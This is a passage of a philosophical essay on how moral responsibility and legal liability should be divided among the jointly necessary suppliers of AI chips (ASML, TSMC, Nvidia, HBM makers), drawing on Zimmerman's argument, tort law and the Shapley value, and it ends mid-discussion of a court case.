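# Dividing moral responsibility among the jointly necessary suppliers of AI hardware

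## The four hardware stages and what it means to be necessary

Moral philosophers have long asked how responsible each agent is for a harm that several agents caused together. The supply of AI hardware is a recent instance of this problem. Companies train frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, on very large numbers of specialised chips. Those chips depend on machines that print extremely fine circuits, factories that run the machines, chip designs, and a special kind of memory. Frontier training would not happen if any one of these four inputs were missing. If such training wrongs people by exposing them to a grave risk, each supplier contributes to the wrong, but it is not obvious how much of the responsibility each one bears.

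A *stage* here means one of the four kinds of input (lithography, fabrication, accelerator design and high-bandwidth memory), not the companies that sell it. Much of the argument depends on this distinction.

### One accelerator, from the lithography machine to the memory

The B300, for example, passes through all four stages. It is an accelerator, a chip designed for AI computation, from the Blackwell generation of the American company Nvidia.

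Its circuits start in a lithography machine, which uses light to transfer a pattern from a plate called a mask onto a wafer of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch firm, sells machines that print with it. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on a network of 5,100 suppliers, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, the work of a group that forecasts the development of AI. The older alternative is immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which focuses the light further through a layer of ultra-pure water. With a technique called multipatterning, which builds up one layer of the chip over several exposures, factories can take DUV machines down to the 7-nanometre "node". (A node is a generation of manufacturing process; a smaller number means a newer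 process with denser circuits.)

Frontier accelerators use newer nodes than that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips on the 4N and 4NP processes of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. It lists Google's TPU v6 and Amazon's Trainium2 on 5 nm, and AMD's MI350 and Google's TPU v7 on 3 nm. Nobody could make these chips in their present form without EUV machines.

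The machine is one of many tools in the factory, or fab, where the manufacturer puts each wafer through many rounds of printing, etching and deposition to make logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Without a leading-edge fab, an accelerator design can't be manufactured. TSMC makes the B300's logic dies, and Epoch AI puts the company's share of all advanced-node fabrication at about 90 percent.

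For frontier accelerators, the 90 percent figure is a better guide to TSMC's dominance than its share of the broader foundry market, which includes chips for displays and power supplies made with much older processes. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5 percent of that broader market's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung at 5.9 percent and China's SMIC at 5.4. Counterpoint Research puts TSMC at 73 percent and Samsung at about 7.

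Samsung and Intel rank next after TSMC in leading-edge chipmaking. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that both brought 2 nm devices to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. The devices were Intel's Panther Lake, a laptop processor, and Samsung's Exynos 2600, a phone processor. They are evidence that other firms can manufacture at that node, but weaker evidence that either firm could take over production of large AI chips. Samsung is also still working to raise its 2 nm yield, the proportion of chips that come out usable.

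Nvidia designs the chips that the fab prints. The designer decides how the chip arranges its arithmetic units and how data moves between them. Without a design made for AI, the fab could not make a chip that trains a frontier model at a practical speed. By Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates, Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon designed much of the rest. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) still put Nvidia's share at about three-fifths in November.

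That share measures theoretical computing power, not money or the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiplies the result by the number of chips delivered. Real performance can differ, and for most of the estimates the top of the uncertainty range is about twice the bottom. The ranking of the leading designers is not in much doubt, though. *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (Martin, 2026), in the trade magazine CRN, describes Nvidia, Google and Amazon as the dominant designers in December, with AMD and Microsoft among the challengers.

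The last stage is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die and supply it with data. Without HBM, the die's arithmetic units would be idle most of the time. The B300 carries 288 gigabytes of it, more than double the 141 on Nvidia's earlier H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) reports estimates that SK Hynix took 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 and Micron 18; the total of 101 is presumably due to rounding. The order is not stable. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15, according to 박's *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (iNews24, 2026). 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서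 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (iNews24, 2026) reports that the investment bank Bernstein thinks Samsung moved ahead in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion in HBM revenue against SK Hynix's $7.6 billion. Bernstein inferred this from regional export statistics, so the lead is uncertain, but no supplier is now far ahead of the other two.

TSMC then joins the logic die and the memory stacks by setting them side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI treats this packaging as a third necessary component, alongside logic and memory. Here, packaging counts as part of fabrication because TSMC does both. TSMC fabricates the logic roughly sixteen weeks before an accelerator ships and packages it roughly eight weeks before, by which point the memory must already be on hand.

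### A necessary stage need not contain a necessary firm

A *necessary contributor* is one without whom the outcome would not have occurred in the circumstances. Applied to the hardware, the definition gives one answer for stages and often another for firms. Write L, F, D and M for the four stages, and let each letter be true when someone supplies that stage. Then, roughly,

frontier training happens only if L and F and D and M.

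Each letter is necessary, because the whole condition is false if any one of them is false. But several firms can make the same letter true, so a firm is necessary only if its stage would fail without it. D is true if Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD supplies enough accelerators, and M is true if SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron together supply enough memory.

Lithography is the clearest case in which both the stage and a single firm are necessary, because ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. TSMC is close to the same position in fabrication, though Samsung and Intel make its necessity less certain. Accelerator design is different, because Nvidia is not necessary to everyone who trains frontier models. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly in chips it designed itself. AMD also counts Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and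 OpenAI among its customers. If any one designer had never existed, the others might well have filled the gap, but frontier training as it exists today would not have been possible if nobody had designed accelerators.

Switching designers does not avoid the earlier stages. TSMC fabricates logic for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD on ASML's machines, which memory makers also use. Some firms also have more than one role. Samsung sells HBM and runs a foundry, and for HBM4, the newest generation of the memory, it makes the bottom chip of each stack on its own 4 nm process, as 박 describes. Google designs accelerators and trains frontier models on them. The companies at the four stages therefore overlap, and anyone who assigns shares of responsibility to stages still has to decide how to divide them among firms.

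Whether a supplier is necessary also depends on how much hardware is needed, so the question has no answer until someone specifies what the supplier is supposed to be necessary for. Suppose that the world's suppliers produce a total amount S of an input, that one of them produces s, and that a training programme needs Q. If the others could redirect all their output to the programme but could not produce more, the supplier is necessary exactly when S − s is less than Q. The HBM figures for the second quarter illustrate this, if we assume for simplicity that shares of revenue equal shares of output. For a programme that needs 60 percent of the world's HBM, SK Hynix is necessary, because Samsung and Micron together could provide only 51 percent. Samsung is not, because the other two could provide 68 percent. For a single training run that needs 5 percent, no memory maker is necessary.

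The same holds for EUV. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped ASML from selling an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, and export controls have kept such machines out of China ever since. According to the AI Futures Project, Chinese fabs are therefore still at 7 nm. Yet Huawei sells accelerators in large numbers. On Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of an H100's speed on paper. Google's TPU v7, made at 3 nm, has about 2.3 times the H100's speed, so it is roughly three times as fast as the Huawei chip. A developer with enough money and electricity could make up some of that difference by using more chips. EUV lithography is therefore necessary for frontier training as companies practise it at the end of 2026, but not strictly necessary for every conceivable large training run. The claim that training "stops" without it should carry that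 qualification.

A firm's past contribution can also be necessary for an outcome that would continue if the firm stopped supplying tomorrow. ASML's past sales were necessary for the chips now in data centres, but those chips would keep running if ASML refused to sell another machine. Responsibility for an outcome concerns what would have happened if the firm had never contributed. The effect of stopping now matters when the firm is deciding what to do next.

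### Three assassins' cases

Simpler examples in which nothing is uncertain make it easier to discuss firms and stages precisely. Philosophers who write about shared responsibility use the following three.

In *One Assassin*, A shoots a victim, V. The bullet strikes with deadly force and V dies.

In *Two Assassins*, A and B independently shoot V. The bullets strike at the same moment, and either alone would have killed V.

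In *Two Assassins (Hardy Victim)*, A and B again shoot V and their bullets strike together. This time V is unusually hardy, which neither assassin knows, and it takes both bullets to kill him.

An act is *sufficient* for an outcome if, given the circumstances, it was enough to bring the outcome about. The qualifier "given the circumstances" is needed because no bullet kills anyone without the laws of physics and a clear line of fire. When people ask who is responsible for a death, they normally treat such facts as background and ask what the shots added. For hardware, the background would include that electricity exists and that engineers know how to train a model. What belongs in the background is partly a matter of choice. Listing four suppliers already involves such a choice, since ASML's own suppliers of lenses and lasers could have been included too.

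Two Assassins is a case of *overdetermination*, in which several acts occur and each alone was enough for the outcome. Hardy Victim is a case of *joint causation*, in which several acts bring about the outcome together and none alone would have been enough. In a further variation, A shoots and kills V while B waits on a rooftop with a loaded rifle and would have fired at the same moment if A had not. B is a *backup*, a substitute that did not act but would have stepped in.

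| Case | Was A's shot necessary? | Was A's shot sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| One Assassin | Yes | Yes |
| Two Assassins (overdetermination) | No | Yes |
| Hardy Victim (joint causation) | Yes | No |
| One shooter and a backup | No | Yes |

In both Two Assassins and the backup case, A is a *redundant contributor*, because V would have died even without A. B also shot V in Two Assassins, and that shot was enough to kill V, whereas in the backup case B only waited but would have shot V if A had not.

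The hardware supply chain contains more than one of these structures. The four stages are jointly necessary, like the two bullets in Hardy Victim, so a developer cannot train a model if any stage is missing. Within a stage, the pattern can change. If a developer buys its accelerators from Nvidia, and AMD would otherwise have filled the order, then AMD is a backup and Nvidia's sale was not necessary to that training run. If the developer bought a full set from each and used both when one would have been enough, the sales would overdetermine the outcome, though this is rarer because accelerators are expensive. If a programme needs the combined output of two memory makers, those two are joint causes within their own stage.

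Real backups are also less reliable than the man on the roof. A rival may have a good chip but no spare factory capacity to make it, or may need years to catch up. *Replaceability* is therefore the probability that someone else would have supplied the same contribution within a stated time if this contributor had not. It is 1 for a firm with a backup that is certain to deliver in that time, and 0 for a firm that nobody could replace in that time. The definition includes a time because a firm that nobody could replace within a year may be quite replaceable within twenty.

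### Responsibility, blame and liability

*Responsibility* here means the kind of relation between an agent and an outcome that can ground blame or a duty to repair. An agent can be responsible for an outcome without deserving blame for it. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life is responsible for the loss of the leg and deserves thanks for it. How much blame or praise an agent deserves also depends on what the agent ought to have done.

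*Liability*, what an agent can be made to pay or bear because of an outcome, is different again. Suppose three factories poison a river and the clean-up costs nine million euros. Their payments should presumably add up to nine million, so one factory's bill may depend on whether the other two are still in business. But its responsibility for the poisoning need not increase if another factory goes bankrupt. Some of the disagreement over shares comes from confusing liability with responsibility, which might not have to add up to a fixed total as payments do.

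Responsibility for an outcome has three dimensions. The causal dimension is how strongly the agent's act is connected to the outcome, although philosophers disagree about whether this connection comes in degrees. The agential dimension is how much control the agent had over the act. A sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp and starts a fire causes the fire but does not control what he does. The epistemic dimension is what the agent knew or should have foreseen. Someone who freely lends a neighbour a ladder is not responsible when lightning strikes the neighbour on it, even if he would certainly have been indoors otherwise, because she could not have foreseen the strike.

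Suppliers of hardware could differ in all three respects. A government might order one of them to sell. Another might sell through a distributor and have little idea where its memory ends up. Such differences could easily outweigh any effect of the supply chain's shape, so the comparisons that follow leave them out. Unless otherwise stated, the suppliers are assumed to act equally freely, know equally well what their products make possible, and have the same aim, which is to sell them. Only the causal dimension varies. Likewise, A has the same intention and beliefs in all three assassin cases, which differ only in what B does and how much it takes to kill V. Another assumption is that a company can be responsible for what it does, as a person can, though some philosophers doubt this.

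None of this shows that any supplier has taken part in a wrong. The question of how to divide responsibility arises only if training frontier models wrongly imposes a grave risk on people. Imposing a risk can be wrong even if no harm follows, as when a drunk driver gets home without hitting anyone, so the responsibility at issue is for imposing the risk, not for a later catastrophe. People seriously dispute whether training is wrong in this way. Some think the risk is small, and others think the benefits justify it. On either view, training is permissible, so suppliers do not share responsibility for a wrong by contributing to it.

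Those who accept the premise have three main answers. The first is that every necessary supplier is fully responsible for imposing the risk, however many others were also necessary. The second is that the suppliers divide one responsibility equally, so each stage bears a quarter if stages are the right things to count. The third is that a supplier's share is larger the harder the supplier is to replace, so ASML would bear more responsibility than a designer whose customers could have gone elsewhere.

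## The case that every necessary contributor is fully responsible

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman set out the main argument for this view in his 1985 paper "Sharing Responsibility". He accepted that several people can be responsible for one outcome, but denied that any of them is less responsible because of the others. He was rejecting the assumption, which people often make without noticing, that every outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility. On that assumption, the people who brought the outcome about have to divide the responsibility among themselves, and each person's share shrinks as their number grows. People who talk of "apportioning" responsibility, or of "shifting" it onto someone else, usually assume something like this.

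### Zimmerman's argument

Even in One Assassin, where A acts alone, A's shot needs the laws of physics and a clear line of fire, and V has to have left his bulletproof vest at home. Zimmerman calls this the "co-operation" of other occurrences and conditions. Every cause needs some, and nobody thinks that this makes A any less responsible. In Hardy Victim the list of conditions is longer by one item, since V dies only if B's bullet hits him as well. The argument then runs:

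1. In One Assassin, A is fully responsible for V's death, although his shot needed the cooperation of other conditions.
2. Hardy Victim differs only in that one of those conditions is another agent's act.
3. Whether a cooperating condition is another agent's act or a fact of nature makes no difference to how responsible A is.
4. So A is fully responsible for V's death in Hardy Victim too.

The same reasoning applies to B, so each of them is as responsible for V's death as a lone killer would be.

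The argument depends mostly on step 3. Suppose that B never turns up, but a loaded rifle falls off a shelf at the right moment and fires the second bullet into V. A does, intends and believes exactly what he did when B was there. Yet if responsibility were a pie, A would have all of it when the rifle fell and only part of it when B fired. A would be less responsible for the killing just because a second killer was there, which is hard to accept.

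This supports the claim that A is equally responsible whether B or the falling rifle supplies the second bullet, but A may still be only *partly* responsible in both cases, because his bullet did only part of the killing. To rule that out, Zimmerman has to treat the second bullet as equivalent to the missing vest. A critic can answer that the bullet is a cause of V's death while the missing vest is mere background, so people who jointly cause a death are each only partly responsible for it. The case for equal shares begins with that answer. Zimmerman held that an act either helps to bring about an outcome or does not, with no degrees of causal contribution, and that "part of the killing" therefore does not describe anything.

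### Two necessary suppliers and a developer

A training programme that needs 60 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory cannot do without SK Hynix, and it cannot do without ASML either. ASML could point out that the logic dies printed on its machines could not have trained anything without the memory. SK Hynix could reply that its memory would have been useless without the programme's logic dies, which only ASML's machines can print. Both statements are true, but if Zimmerman is right, neither is an excuse, because each company has only named something else its own product needed to have its effect.

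The falling rifle example can be adapted to AI hardware. If memory stacks were mined ready to use, like salt, memory would be another natural resource used in training, and ASML would still have sold the same machines with the same knowledge of what they make possible. It is hard to see why ASML is any less responsible in the real world, where companies make the memory.

Suppliers do not train models themselves, though. A developer decides to do that, and courts have long accepted that someone else's deliberate act can reduce a defendant's responsibility when it comes between the defendant's act and the harm. Zimmerman did not think intervening agents are special in this way. Suppose A plants a bomb outside V's house and lights the fuse, which fizzles out. B, another enemy of V, happens to walk past and relights it, and the bomb kills V. A seems less responsible than if the fuse had burned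 down the first time. But the same seems true if lightning relights the fuse, so B's guilt cannot explain the difference.

Zimmerman's tentative explanation was that other people's actions are often hard to foresee and control. This would do little to excuse hardware companies, because although they cannot control what a developer does, they can almost certainly foresee it, since accelerators are made for AI computation. Another explanation of the bomb case is that A's act was not enough to kill V without help, which leads back to the dispute over joint causes.

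### Individualism, and why "full" does not mean "sole"

These comparisons rely on *Individualism*, the principle that how responsible an agent is for an outcome depends entirely on facts about the agent, the outcome and the relations between them. Other people can still bring those facts about. If B slips A a drug that causes violent outbursts, and A injures V during one of them, A is not responsible for the injury because he had no control over what he did. That lack of control is a fact about A, and it would excuse him just as well if he had swallowed the drug by accident.

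Individualism conflicts with treating responsibility as a pie. Suppose that each of the four stages has one supplier, and that the four suppliers share responsibility equally. It then turns out that the memory maker is not responsible at all, because a government forced it to sell. The other three shares would have to grow from a quarter to a third. Individualism does not allow this, because nothing about those three companies or what they did has changed.

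But Individualism does not settle how responsible the three companies are. Someone who thinks that joint causes are only partly responsible can also accept it, as long as how responsible they are does not depend on whether the other cause is a responsible agent. The case for full responsibility also requires Zimmerman's claim that needing others' cooperation does not reduce a contributor's responsibility. A formal measure by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern also gives every necessary contributor the maximum score, though for a different reason.

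An agent is *fully* responsible when the agent's own connection to the outcome lacks nothing, and *solely* responsible when nobody else is responsible. In One Assassin, A is both. In Two Assassins, where either bullet would have been enough, Zimmerman holds that A is fully but not solely responsible. In the case where the rifle falls off the shelf, A is solely responsible, although Zimmerman's critics would say A is only partly responsible.

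In ordinary speech, people confuse full responsibility with sole responsibility. A government that calls its enemy fully responsible for a war usually means that it bears no responsibility itself, which doesn't follow. Even if a developer is fully responsible for training a dangerous model, that would not clear the companies that sold it the hardware. Four suppliers can each be fully responsible without adding up to an impossible 400 percent, because the percentages are not shares of a single total.

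### The problem of minor suppliers

Zimmerman's view may seem to make far too many people fully responsible. Suppose that one of ASML's 5,100 suppliers is a small firm that makes a valve nobody else could have made in time. The valve is then as necessary to frontier training as the machine around it, and its maker appears to be as responsible as ASML for any risk that the training imposes. The same appears true of the parents of the engineer who designed the valve. If responsibility were divided among contributors, each of these people would have a tiny share, but on Zimmerman's view their responsibility does not shrink as the number of contributors grows.

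Defenders reply that being necessary establishes only causal responsibility. Vallentyne (2010), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, also requires that the agent chose autonomously and believed, or should have believed, that the choice was connected to the outcome. The engineer's parents could not have foreseen frontier training, so they are not responsible for it. The valve maker may not be responsible either, if it sells through a distributor and its staff have no reason to connect their valves with AI. (Vallentyne also argues that responsibility can be partial, so he supports the defenders only on this point.) Many other firms are excluded because they were never necessary, such as a maker of standard screws with plenty of competitors.

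That covers most of the 5,100, but not a minor supplier that knows what it is doing. If the valve maker understands what the machine is for, and that nobody else can make the valve, the valve's size and price do not reduce its responsibility. Rothstein (2002), in *Brief of Amici Curiae of American Law Professors in Support of Respondents*, gives an example that makes this easier to accept. Exactly three people, acting independently, each carelessly put one drop of poison into someone's coffee, and it takes three drops to kill. Rothstein regards each as fully responsible for the death, even though each added only one drop. Perhaps the valve maker seems innocent because we assume it knows little, not because it contributes little.

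Even so, the reply makes responsibility depend heavily on knowledge. If a campaigner told the valve maker what its valves make possible, the firm would go from having no responsibility to having full responsibility for later sales of the same valve. A defender can accept this too, because a woman who lends her neighbour a ladder is in a different position once he tells her he plans to use it to burgle a house.

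It is less clear how much a supplier has to know. Perhaps it can be fully responsible without foreseeing the particular outcome, if it should have known that its product created a large enough risk of that kind of outcome. Philosophers disagree about this condition, and depending on who is right, the number of fully responsible suppliers could be four or several hundred.

### The problem of ranking contributors

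If every necessary contributor is fully responsible, they all seem to be equally responsible. But most people would want to distinguish a company that lobbied for ever larger training runs from one that had misgivings about the orders it filled.

The reply is that equally responsible contributors can deserve different amounts of blame. Suppose that a bomb needs two ingredients. A shopkeeper sells the bomber one of them, and a laboratory's security officer sells him the other, which it was her job to keep locked up. Both know what he intends, and both act freely. On Zimmerman's view they are equally responsible for the explosion, but the officer also violated a duty that the shopkeeper did not have, and she deserves more blame for it. A hardware supplier could be in her position if it had promised to stop selling once there was evidence of serious danger, but kept selling anyway.

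This view accounts well for differences of motive and duty, but not for differences in causal structure alone. If ASML and a necessary memory maker act equally freely, know the same things and have the same aim, they are equally responsible and equally to blame, even if it would take twenty years to replace ASML and only one to replace the memory maker. Someone who thinks ASML is more to blame must either reject the view or find the difference in ASML's duties. ASML might, for instance, have had a stronger duty to refuse because its refusal would have achieved more. Replaceability would then affect how much blame ASML deserves but not its responsibility for the outcome.

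### Joint and several liability

Courts meet the same problem when several defendants cause one injury, and their traditional answer resembles Zimmerman's. Under *joint and several liability*, each defendant legally responsible for an indivisible harm is liable for all of it. The victim may recover the full loss from any one of them, but no more than that in total. The defendant who paid may then claim *contribution* from the rest. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* gives the example of a patient injured in an operation, who may sue the surgeon, the anaesthetist, the hospital and the nurses. Each of them who was negligent is liable for the whole injury.

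A harm is indivisible if no part of it can be attributed to one defendant alone. When dogs with different owners attack a flock, each dog kills particular sheep, so the harm is divisible at least in principle, whereas a death is indivisible. Pollution can cause either kind of harm, as two illustrations in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, show. If two companies spill oil into a stream in the proportions 70 to 30 and spoil the water for industrial use, a court can divide the damages in those proportions. But if the oil catches fire and burns down a barn, each company is liable for the whole barn. Rothstein considers the two treatments inconsistent.

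Frontier training is more like the barn. Nobody could divide the risk into a part from the memory and a part from the lithography, because there would be no trained model if either were missing.

The courts' reasoning is also close to Individualism. In 1941 an American appeals court explained that a defendant who must pay for the whole injury does so because his own conduct was a cause of it, not because he is responsible for what the other defendant did. Judges and juries assign percentages to defendants, but Rothstein argues that these only compare one defendant with another. If two equally careless drivers break someone's leg, each is 50 percent responsible in comparison with the other, but neither was half negligent or caused half of the break.

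In *Norfolk & Western Railway Co. v. Ayers* (2003), the case for which the law professors wrote their brief, six former railway workers with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, sued the railway. One of them, Carl Butler, had worked with asbestos elsewhere for 33 years and had been exposed to it at the railway for only three months. The trial judge told the jury to make no deduction for exposure elsewhere, so long as the railway was negligent and its dust had contributed to the disease, however slightly. The US Supreme Court agreed that the workers could recover all their damages from the railway, which could then seek a share of the payment from anyone else liable. This goes further than full responsibility for necessary contributors, since a slight contribution need not be a necessary one. The justices based their decision on the wording of a 1908 statute and a century of precedent, not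 on a theory of moral responsibility.

### A loss of 100 and an insolvent defendant

Suppose four companies, one from each hardware stage, are liable for an indivisible loss of 100, and a court would divide the burden equally, at 25 each. The memory maker is insolvent and can pay nothing. The victim sues the lithography company, which pays 100. It recovers 25 from the chipmaker and 25 from the accelerator designer, so it bears the remaining 50 itself.

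This is hard on the lithography company, which pays twice as much as the other two only because the victim chose to sue it. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Liability of Multiple Defendants* (2014) proposes correcting this with a "supplementary contribution", which would spread the missing share over the solvent defendants in proportion to their own shares. If a company's share is s and the solvent companies' shares total T, the company pays 100 × s/T. Here each of the three would pay 100 × 25/75, or about 33.3.

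Under *several-only* (or proportionate) liability, each company owes the victim only its own 25, so the victim collects 75 and bears the rest of the loss.

| | Joint and several, lithography company sued | With supplementary contribution | Several-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim recovers | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Lithography company finally pays | 50 | 33.3 | 25 |
| Chipmaker finally pays | 25 | 33.3 | 25 |
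| Accelerator designer finally pays | 25 | 33.3 | 25 |
| Memory maker (insolvent) pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shares need not be equal. If the court set them at 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the designer with the share of 20 were insolvent, the others would pay 50, 37.5 and 12.5 with supplementary contribution. The victim would still recover 100. Courts usually set shares by weighing fault and causal role together, which is imprecise. Ferey and Dehez (2016) offer a formula as a benchmark in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*.

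The rules differ most when nearly everyone is insolvent. If only the company with the share of 10 can pay, it pays 100 under joint and several liability but 10 under several-only liability. The New Zealand Law Commission thought joint and several liability could be plainly unjust to such a minor defendant, and recommended letting courts grant relief. According to Barker and Steele's *Drifting Towards Proportionate Liability*, the victim would still always have to recover at least half of the loss.

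Defendants and their insurers complain more broadly that joint and several liability makes a company pay for more than its own responsibility. They assume that responsibility is a fixed total to be divided among the contributors. If the company was fully responsible for the whole loss, it does not pay for more than its responsibility by covering all of it.

But joint and several liability does not prove that the company was fully responsible, either. The New Zealand commissioners argued that somebody has to bear an insolvent defendant's share, and that it should be someone who helped to cause the loss rather than the innocent victim. A person could agree with them and still think that each of the four companies was only a quarter responsible.

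Legislatures have also changed the rule often enough that it makes poor evidence about morality. Barker and Steele count only eight American states with pure joint and several liability and eight with pure proportionate liability; most of the others mix the two. Australia introduced proportionate liability for property damage and financial loss between 2002 and 2005, after an insurance company collapsed and professional groups lobbied for the change, but it kept the old rule for personal injury. Barker and Steele found no good general ethical argument for the change.

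The worked example supports the more modest point that each of the four companies can be answerable to the victim for the full 100 while their shares among themselves add up to 100. The victim's claim is separate from how the defendants settle accounts with each other, so someone who thinks every supplier is fully responsible can still divide the cost among them.

### The EU directive, and a loss with no claimant

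The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on defective products, separates what a company owes the victim from what the companies owe one another. Under Article 12, victims can hold two or more companies jointly and severally liable if they are liable for the same damage. Article 14 lets a company that has compensated the victim pursue the others under national law. A company owes the victim no less when a third party also helped cause the damage, though it may owe less if the victim was at fault. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and its 1985 predecessor continues to govern earlier ones.

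A manufacturer that builds a small firm's defective software into its product and has to compensate a victim cannot recover the money from that firm if it agreed by contract not to. This provision does not affect the victim's claim.

A supplier is not liable under these rules merely for being necessary. The maker of a component is liable only if the component was defective and made the finished product defective, and not if the fault lay in the product's design or in instructions from the product's manufacturer. A memory stack that works properly would hardly count as defective just because a developer used it to train a dangerous model.

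Compensation also requires that someone has suffered a loss. The EU rules cover death, injury, and damage to property or data, so they do not compensate people whom a training run has so far only put at risk. Similarly, in *Ayers* the US Supreme Court restated its earlier ruling that railway workers who have breathed asbestos but are not ill cannot recover damages for their distress.

If the harm occurs, it may far exceed the suppliers' assets. The European Union allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims when the liable companies are insolvent, but those schemes require functioning states. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to claim the 100 and no court to award it. Suppliers can be morally responsible for imposing a risk before anyone has a claim for damages. If frontier training is wrong because of the risk, they are responsible as soon as it takes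 place, while the people at risk are alive to demand an answer and the suppliers may still be able to reduce the danger.

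## The case for equal shares

Zimmerman's critics hold that B's bullet in Hardy Victim is a cause of V's death and the missing bulletproof vest is not. If they are right, A did only part of the killing.

### Why a joint cause may be only partly responsible

This view needs a definition of a cause. On one account, several events *collectively cause* an outcome if together they were sufficient for it in the circumstances, and no smaller set of them would have been. A cause is any event in such a group, much as an author of a book is any one of the people who wrote it together.

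In One Assassin, the group has one member, A's shot. In Two Assassins, there are two such groups, each with one shot. V's death then has two complete causes, and A's connection to it is as strong as if B had not fired. Zimmerman and his critics agree about that case. In Hardy Victim, there is only one group, and it contains both shots. V died partly but not wholly because of A, so A is less responsible than in One Assassin.

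The account must also include a reason to leave the vest out of the group. The philosopher J. L. Mackie observed that people name causes against a background that they hold fixed, which he called a causal field. For example, an investigator explaining why a house burned down does not cite the oxygen in the air. The background depends on the purpose of the question. When the question is who is responsible, people tend to hold fixed whatever was normal, which can mean statistically typical, working as designed, or permitted by the rules. It is normal not to wear a bulletproof vest, but it is not normal for a second assassin to open fire or for a rifle to fall off a shelf and go off.

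The account therefore also counts the falling rifle as a cause, but nobody is responsible for it, so the partial responsibilities need not add up to a whole. If a government forces the memory maker to sell, the other three suppliers each still bear a quarter of the responsibility, because memory is still one of the four causes.

Nothing so far shows that the shares are equal. A's responsibility depends on how much his shot contributed to making the two shots sufficient to kill V. If V bled to death and three-quarters of the blood came from the wound A gave him, A presumably contributed more than B.

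### The Shapley value

The two bullets can be compared by the blood loss each causes, but a lithography machine and a stack of memory have no such common measure. Price is not a suitable one, because it reflects costs and bargaining power. The stages can be compared only by what happens when one is missing, and in that respect all four are alike, since no three of them achieve anything without the fourth. If the causal structure does not distinguish the stages, it gives no reason to assign more responsibility to one than to another.

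The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, makes this reasoning exact. Imagine that the participants arrive one at a time, in random order, and credit each with whatever its arrival adds. Its share is the average of what it adds over all possible orders. Write v(S) for what a group S would bring about without anyone else, s for the number of members in S, and n for the number of participants. Then

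share of i = the sum, over every group S containing i, of [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)].

The first bracket is the probability that i arrives just after the other members of S and before everyone else. The second is what i adds by arriving then.

If all n participants are necessary, v is 1 for the complete group and 0 for every smaller one. A participant then adds something only if it arrives last, and it adds everything. Putting s = n in the formula gives (n − 1)! × 0! / n!, which is 1/n. Four monopolists, one at each hardware stage, can arrive in 24 orders. Each of them is last in six, so each gets 6/24, or a quarter. (The shares are no longer equal if some participants can stand in for others.)

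Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms, which Ferey and Dehez restate in legal terms:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the whole, so the victim recovers the full loss and no more.
- *Null player*: anyone who adds nothing to any group pays nothing.
- *Symmetry*: two participants who add the same amount to every group pay the same.
- *Additivity*: if a case consists of two separate harms, each participant pays the same total whether a court settles them together or one by one.

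To illustrate additivity, suppose polluters A and B are both necessary for the ruin of one fish farm, a loss of 60, and B and C are both necessary for the ruin of another, a loss of 40. If each loss is split equally, A owes 30, B owes 50 (30 for the first farm and 20 for the second), and C owes 20, whether the losses are decided in one hearing or two.

Efficiency is the condition that matters most here. It is hard to object to when people are dividing a bill, because the bill must be paid in full and only once. Applied to responsibility, however, it is the pie assumption in mathematical form. Shapley's theorem shows how to divide a fixed total, and Zimmerman objects that responsibility has no fixed total. The partial-cause account does not need one either. In Two Assassins, it makes each assassin fully responsible, while the Shapley value gives each of them half the responsibility. The two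 main arguments for dividing responsibility therefore do not support quite the same conclusion.

### Dividing damages

Courts have a fixed total to divide, at least when they settle what defendants owe one another. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) use the Shapley value to analyse injuries that one wrongdoer causes and another makes worse.

One of their cases is *Webb v Barclays Bank*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 2001. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, stumbled on her employer's badly maintained forecourt. Doctors at a hospital trust then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled with her for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the trust. The court put the harm from the fall alone at £53,945 and from the amputation at £112,008. The bank had to bear all of the first sum, since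 the trust had no part in the fall. But the amputation would not have happened without the negligence of both, because without the fall Mrs Webb would not have been in the doctors' care.

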